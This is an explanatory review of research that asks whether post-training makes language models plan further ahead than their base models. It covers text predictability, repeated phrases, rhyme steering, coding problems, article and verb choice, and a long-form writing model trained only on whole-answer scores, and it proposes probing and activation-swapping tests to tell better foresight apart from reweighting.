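Post-trained models score higher than their base models on most, but not all, tests of planning. The scores are hard to interpret because post-training also makes a model's text more predictable, makes the model more likely to rhyme when a prompt calls for verse, and improves its code. Any of these changes could raise a planning score even if the model plans no further ahead than before.

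### Predictable text is easier to probe

In 2024, Li and colleagues made an early direct comparison of base Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model on whole-answer scores that reflect human preferences. The models they compared are several generations old, but newer comparisons have the same problems of interpretation.

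Post-training had made the models consistently worse at predicting other people's writing across nine collections of text, from Wikipedia to conversations with chat assistants, and further training on each collection didn't close the gap with their base models. When guessing the last word of a story passage, the base version of Llama 2 70B made 6.2 wrong guesses on average before it reached the right word, while the post-trained version made 8.6.

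On text by people, the post-trained models were slightly less certain than the base models. But when the models predicted their own writing, the post-trained models gave their most likely next token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, while the base models stayed well below 0.7. So post-training had led the models to write the kind of text they could predict, rather than just making every prediction more confident.

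To test whether the post-trained model's activations also contained more information about later tokens, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. The probes predicted the tokens one, two and three places beyond the next one. They were more accurate for the post-trained model than for the base model when each model wrote its own text.

The post-trained model's later text is easier to predict than the base model's, but this is weak evidence of planning. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the post-trained model writing more predictable text. To show planning, the probes would have to beat a predictor that sees only the text, a check that Jung and colleagues used for stories.

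Another result from the same experiment suggests that the base model already has much of the necessary foresight. Li and colleagues also trained probes on each model's activations to predict text that the other model had written. The base model's activations predicted the post-trained model's text better than the post-trained model's activations predicted the base model's text. But the two sets of text differ in difficulty, so this result doesn't show which model looks further ahead. Testing that would require giving both models the same text.

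### The same phrases in a hundred answers

Li and colleagues found more striking differences in longer answers. They had each model answer 80 short prompts, 100 times each. On average, the most common ten-token sequence in the post-trained model's answers to a prompt appeared in 60% of them, almost twice the share for the base model. About a quarter of the post-trained model's answers to a prompt shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

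A model that writes less varied text repeats itself more, so the researchers tried to make the two models equally varied. They used nucleus sampling, which picks each token from only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. A lower threshold gives less varied text. The table shows how many of the four-token sequences in the answers were distinct.

| Model and threshold | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
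|---|---|---|
| Base, 0.9 | 83% | 81% |
| Base, 0.7 | 40% | 49% |
| Post-trained, 0.9 | 45% | 44% |

The figures were fairly close with a threshold of 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the post-trained ones, but the post-trained models still reused long sequences much more. Most of their variety was in the stretches between the repeated phrases.

The researchers then lined up the 100 answers to each prompt with a program that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appear at the same point in the alignment in at least a fifth of the answers. When they asked the post-trained Llama 2 70B about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all its answers contained the same long phrases in the same order, with varying text in between. The base model's answers to a question about gene editing shared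 no such phrases. The post-trained models' answers overlapped most at the beginning and the end.

Li and colleagues describe the anchor spans as an implicit blueprint. The answers diverge and then come together again, which looks like the result of a model having planned which points to reach, but a model could also produce this pattern by improvising. For example, after it explains the syntax of two languages, the usual next topic may be how they handle types, however it worded the explanation. A standard closing sentence could also bring the answers back together.

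High confidence also produces long repeated phrases without any planning. If a model follows its most likely token with a probability of 0.9 at each step, it will write the same ten tokens about 35% of the time, compared with about 1% at a probability of 0.65. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real models are more confident at some tokens than at others and the lower threshold for the base models removes part of the difference.

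Li and colleagues compared only finished answers. They didn't test whether changing an early representation of an anchor span would change the text leading up to that span.

### Rhyming by base and post-trained models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models on couplets, including 11 pairs of base and post-trained versions of the same model. The remaining model, Qwen3 32B, had no pair because Alibaba hadn't released its base version. The post-trained models generally rhymed better and tended to score higher on the planning measures, so Maar and colleagues conclude that typical post-training may boost planning.

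Some of these measures record how much steering changes a model's predictions before the rhyme. The researchers take a second line that the model has written and compute its prediction at each token, with and without steering towards another rhyme. They count how often the most likely next token changes, and how often the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a fixed amount. They also note how early in the line the first change appears. In one example, steering Gemma 3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely word after "Now", the first word of the line, from "it" to "all".

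The base versions of Gemma 2 are one clear exception to the pattern. They score unusually high on the measure of how much the probabilities differ, but not on the other measures. Maar and colleagues suspect that the high scores come from the fixed threshold and don't reflect more planning.

Their most informative result is that Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, the two models that responded strongly to steering at the line break, did so in both their base and post-trained versions. So these models had already learned to plan at the line break during pretraining. The base models also beat chance on the regeneration test. Post-training may strengthen rhyme planning in these models, but the planning starts in pretraining.

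It is hard to tell how much post-training strengthens planning, because all the rhyme measures rise with rhyming ability. The post-trained Gemma 3 1B rhymes better than the base versions of the Llama and Qwen models, most of which are several times larger. This is partly because Gemma models are generally good at rhyme. Post-training probably also helps by teaching a model to treat the heading "A rhyming couplet:" as a request for a rhyme. A base model may instead comment on the poem or start another one, since ordinary text contains these too.

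This effect can be large. When Jacopin tested the base version of Gemma 2 2B, it rhymed only after he added an example couplet. The example can't have improved the model's ability to plan ahead, because it didn't change the weights. Maar and colleagues gave their models only the heading and the first line, so they may have underestimated what the base models can do.

The regeneration test has another problem, because each model fills the gaps in its own lines. Suppose that for one gap, the base model gives a word with the right rhyme a probability of 40% and three other words 20% each. If post-training makes the model more confident by squaring these probabilities and rescaling them, the rhyming word rises to 57%. The score goes up even though the line is the same. Researchers could avoid this by having one separate model fill the gaps in both versions' lines. Any remaining difference would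 then have to come from the lines.

On neutral questions about nouns, steering worked better on the post-trained models than on their base models, but on questions that strongly suggested one noun, there was no clear difference. Maar and colleagues suggest that in the latter questions the plan is spread over more positions, so steering at a single token can't affect all of it.

### Competing plans in code

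Among the Python problems that Nainani and colleagues studied, the post-trained version of Gemma-2-2B solved 13 by planning and 11 by improvising. The base version failed on six of the 13 planned problems and none of the improvised ones. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been in the planned group only about 1.3% of the time.

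A bigger worry than chance is how the researchers selected the problems. They kept only those that the post-trained model solved, so it scored 100% in both groups, and the base model could only match it or do worse. If they had kept only problems that the base model solved, the post-trained model might have been the one with failures.

Unlike this selection, a difference in difficulty could explain why the base model failed only on planned problems. A problem that calls for a formula or a particular way of sorting is probably harder than one the model can solve by writing the obvious next line. The test for planning may also favour problems that the post-trained model only just solves, because a strong edit can disrupt it more easily on these. A slightly weaker model would tend to fail on the same problems, whether or not it planned less.

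Nainani and colleagues also applied their test for planning to the base model, to find out why it had failed. They found that it often planned too, but less successfully. For the tetrahedral numbers, like the post-trained model, it had features pointing to the "2" in the correct formula, but competing minus-sign features led it to write 1 + 2(*n* − 1) until the researchers suppressed those features.

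The base model failed differently when it had to arrange digits into the largest number. It planned for "max", while the post-trained model planned to sort the digits. The researchers found no sign of the sorting plan in the base model, so suppressing a rival plan couldn't have corrected its answer. Without its sorting plan, the post-trained model made the same mistake as the base model.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that post-training refines existing planning rather than creating it. The tetrahedral numbers problem supports this well, since the base model had the correct plan but followed a worse one. The digits problem fits less well, because the post-trained model had a plan that the base model seemed to lack. One detailed example of each kind isn't enough to tell which is more common.

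### Articles, verbs and the kind of text a model has practised

Hanna and Ameisen found that post-training can leave a model slightly worse at a task that requires planning. They mainly studied post-trained Qwen-3 models, but also tested the base versions on two tasks, choosing between "a" and "an" and choosing between "is" and "are". At every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the base model chose "an" correctly more often than the post-trained model. The two versions did about equally well on "a".

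The verbs gave the opposite result. Both versions usually wrote "are" when it was correct, but only the post-trained models learned to write "is" reliably. The base models, like the small post-trained ones, gave the right number even after the wrong verb, so arithmetic wasn't the problem.

Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the models' training text. Sentences about accountants and biologists resemble pretraining text, while sums about cats and dogs resemble the maths problems that developers emphasise in post-training. The small loss on "an" also fits Li and colleagues' finding that post-trained models get worse at predicting ordinary text.

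This explanation agrees with a more general point in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The Qwen-3 models seem to learn to plan for each task separately, depending on how common the task is and how much it affects the training loss. They don't use one planning mechanism for every task. If so, post-training should improve planning on the tasks it trains and may weaken it on others. Whether post-trained models plan more than their base models may therefore depend on the task.

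These comparisons cover only what the models wrote. Hanna and Ameisen didn't trace circuits in the base models, so it isn't known whether those that failed to write "is" lacked a representation of the number 1 at that point or had one too weak to affect the verb.

### More foresight, or more use of the same foresight

The main rival explanation, from the early debate over ChatGPT's rhymes, is that post-training doesn't change a model's ability to predict later text and only gives more weight to the predictions it already makes.

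This kind of reweighting can have large effects. Suppose that 30% of the time, a base model ends a line with the rhyme it found in advance. If post-training multiplies the odds of that ending by six, the model will write it 72% of the time. It will rhyme more and write more predictable text, although its ability to find a rhyme in advance is unchanged.

Reweighting counts as a change in planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because a representation that used to have little effect now helps determine the text. But it is a smaller change than learning to represent upcoming words that the base model couldn't. If post-training only reweights, the base model already contains any plans its post-trained version will have, and researchers could look for them there.

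Several results fit reweighting. The base and post-trained versions of two Gemma models both plan at the line break, and suppressing one plan in the base Gemma-2-2B was enough for a better one to replace it. Boosting the noun features in the mid-sized Qwen-3 models also made "an" much more likely. Those models were already post-trained, but the result shows how much strengthening a weak plan can help a model.

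Higher confidence alone can't explain the improvement on "is". Hanna and Ameisen recorded each model's most likely next token, and making a model more confident in all its preferences doesn't change which token is most likely. Post-training must have made "is" more likely relative to "are", either by giving more weight to an existing representation of the answer or by making that representation available earlier.

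Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by reading the finished text. A model that plans better but always picks its safest rhyme could write the same lines as one that relies more heavily on an old plan. Token probabilities don't help much either, since both changes make the planned word more likely. Researchers have to compare the activations of the base and post-trained models, which they can do in several ways.

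The simplest test is to have both versions read the same couplets, written by poets or a third model, and train probes to predict each couplet's last word from the activations at the line break. Because the text is the same, neither version gains from writing more predictably. If post-training has improved foresight, the probes should do better on the post-trained version, especially for words that a predictor given only the text can't guess. If post-training has only done reweighting, the probes should do about equally well on both versions.

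Researchers could compare the models in more detail by examining their features. To explain why their mid-sized models often failed to write "an", Hanna and Ameisen considered whether the features for the noun, or the connections from those features to the ones for "an", were missing or too weak. Researchers could ask the same about the verb task, using prompts on which the base model writes "are" and the post-trained model correctly writes "is". If the features for the number 1 are as active before the verb in the base model as in the post-trained model, post-training has strengthened the connections, which is reweighting. If those features appear only in the post-trained model, it has gained foresight.

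Researchers could also copy activations between the two models, since they have the same architecture. If the post-trained model performs as well with the base model's activations at the line break as with its own, the base model's stored plan was already good enough, and post-training changed how later positions use it. If it performs worse, its own activations may contain a better plan, or post-training may only have changed how the model stores the same information.

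As a last check, researchers could give the base model a few example couplets to prompt it to rhyme, then boost its rhyme features until it rhymes as often as the post-trained model. If post-training only reweights existing features, the words leading up to the rhyme should then suit it equally well in both models. A remaining gap would suggest that post-training had also taught the model something more about preparing a line.

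### What post-training includes

Even if post-trained models clearly planned more than their base models, that wouldn't show that scoring whole answers caused the difference. Most of the post-trained models in these comparisons are companies' finished products. Besides scores, their training typically includes example answers and often distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers. Any of these could improve a model's planning.

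Training on example answers is a serious alternative explanation for any extra planning in post-trained models, because these answers tend to be more orderly than ordinary text. If most of them state their points first and then cover them in order, looking ahead helps a model predict them. Distillation could have a stronger effect. If a large model plans its rhymes, its couplets will contain words that lead up to them, and a small model trained on those couplets will predict them better if it represents the rhyme early. Neither explanation requires scoring the model's own writing.

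The comparisons by Maar and colleagues, Nainani and colleagues, and Hanna and Ameisen therefore test the combined effect of everything done to turn the base model into the released one. The verb task has the same problem, because the post-trained models could just as easily have learned to write "is" from worked examples in mathematics as from scores on their answers.

### When a score rewards a written plan

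In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used scores alone to train the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. They did not show it example answers first, and they used no KL penalty. For each request, the model wrote a group of texts. Training then made those that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Each text's score combined three parts. The first measured whether the length suited the request. For example, a 1,500-word text would get 0.56 out of 1 if at least 2,700 words were expected. The second came from a reward model, trained on human preferences between texts, that judged qualities such as fluency and coherence. The third checked that the text had the required format and didn't repeat itself. All three apply to the whole text, so this is a fairly direct test of what whole-answer scores encourage.

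Wu and colleagues trained two versions of a language model. One wrote its text directly, while the other first wrote a section of reasoning in which the prompt asked it to plan, outline and review the work. The reasoning version's writing scores started close to zero because it first had to learn the format, but it later overtook the other version. Its reasoning grew steadily longer during training.

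The researchers also compared both versions with six other models on 100 writing requests and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. The version that planned in writing scored about 1,200 and the direct version about 700. On the usual Elo scale, a 500-point gap means the stronger side should win about 95% of the time.

This suggests that a score on the whole text can reward planning, but the planning here is written out. A model can reread its outline, so it doesn't need to keep the overall structure of a long text in its activations. Training that allows written plans may therefore do little to encourage hidden planning over long distances, and could even make it less necessary. The model would still have to plan within a sentence, because an outline doesn't specify details such as whether to write "a" or "an".

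The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from planning. The reasoning section gave the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it began the text. The prompt also asked it to consider style and audience and to revise its work. Researchers could test whether a model uses its plan by replacing its outline with one for a different structure and checking whether the text follows the new outline. To measure how much the plan improves the text, they would also need a comparison with reasoning of the same length but no outline.

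The reward model for writing was built on Qwen2.5-72B, which also judged the comparison, so the judge may have given higher ratings to some of the same features that training had rewarded. But the researchers trained both versions with that reward model, so this overlap can't easily explain the whole gap between them.

More training on existing text also helped a lot. For a third version, Wu and colleagues first trained the base model to predict another 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, reports and academic papers. About 1% of the tokens were reasoning by the version that planned in writing. This model had a rating above 1,000 before it received any scores and ended at around 1,400. A model can evidently learn much of what makes a long text good by predicting good long texts, though the small share of reasoning probably helped this one learn the format early.

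The version that wrote directly is more relevant to hidden planning because it couldn't write an outline first, so any planning it learned had to take place in its activations or in the text itself. Its rating rose from about 200 to over 600 during training. The gain may have come from better planning, or only from a more suitable length and smoother sentences. Wu and colleagues judged the model by its texts, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. But this model and its base differ only by training on whole-answer scores, so running the same tests for hidden planning on both would avoid the mixture of causes in the other comparisons.
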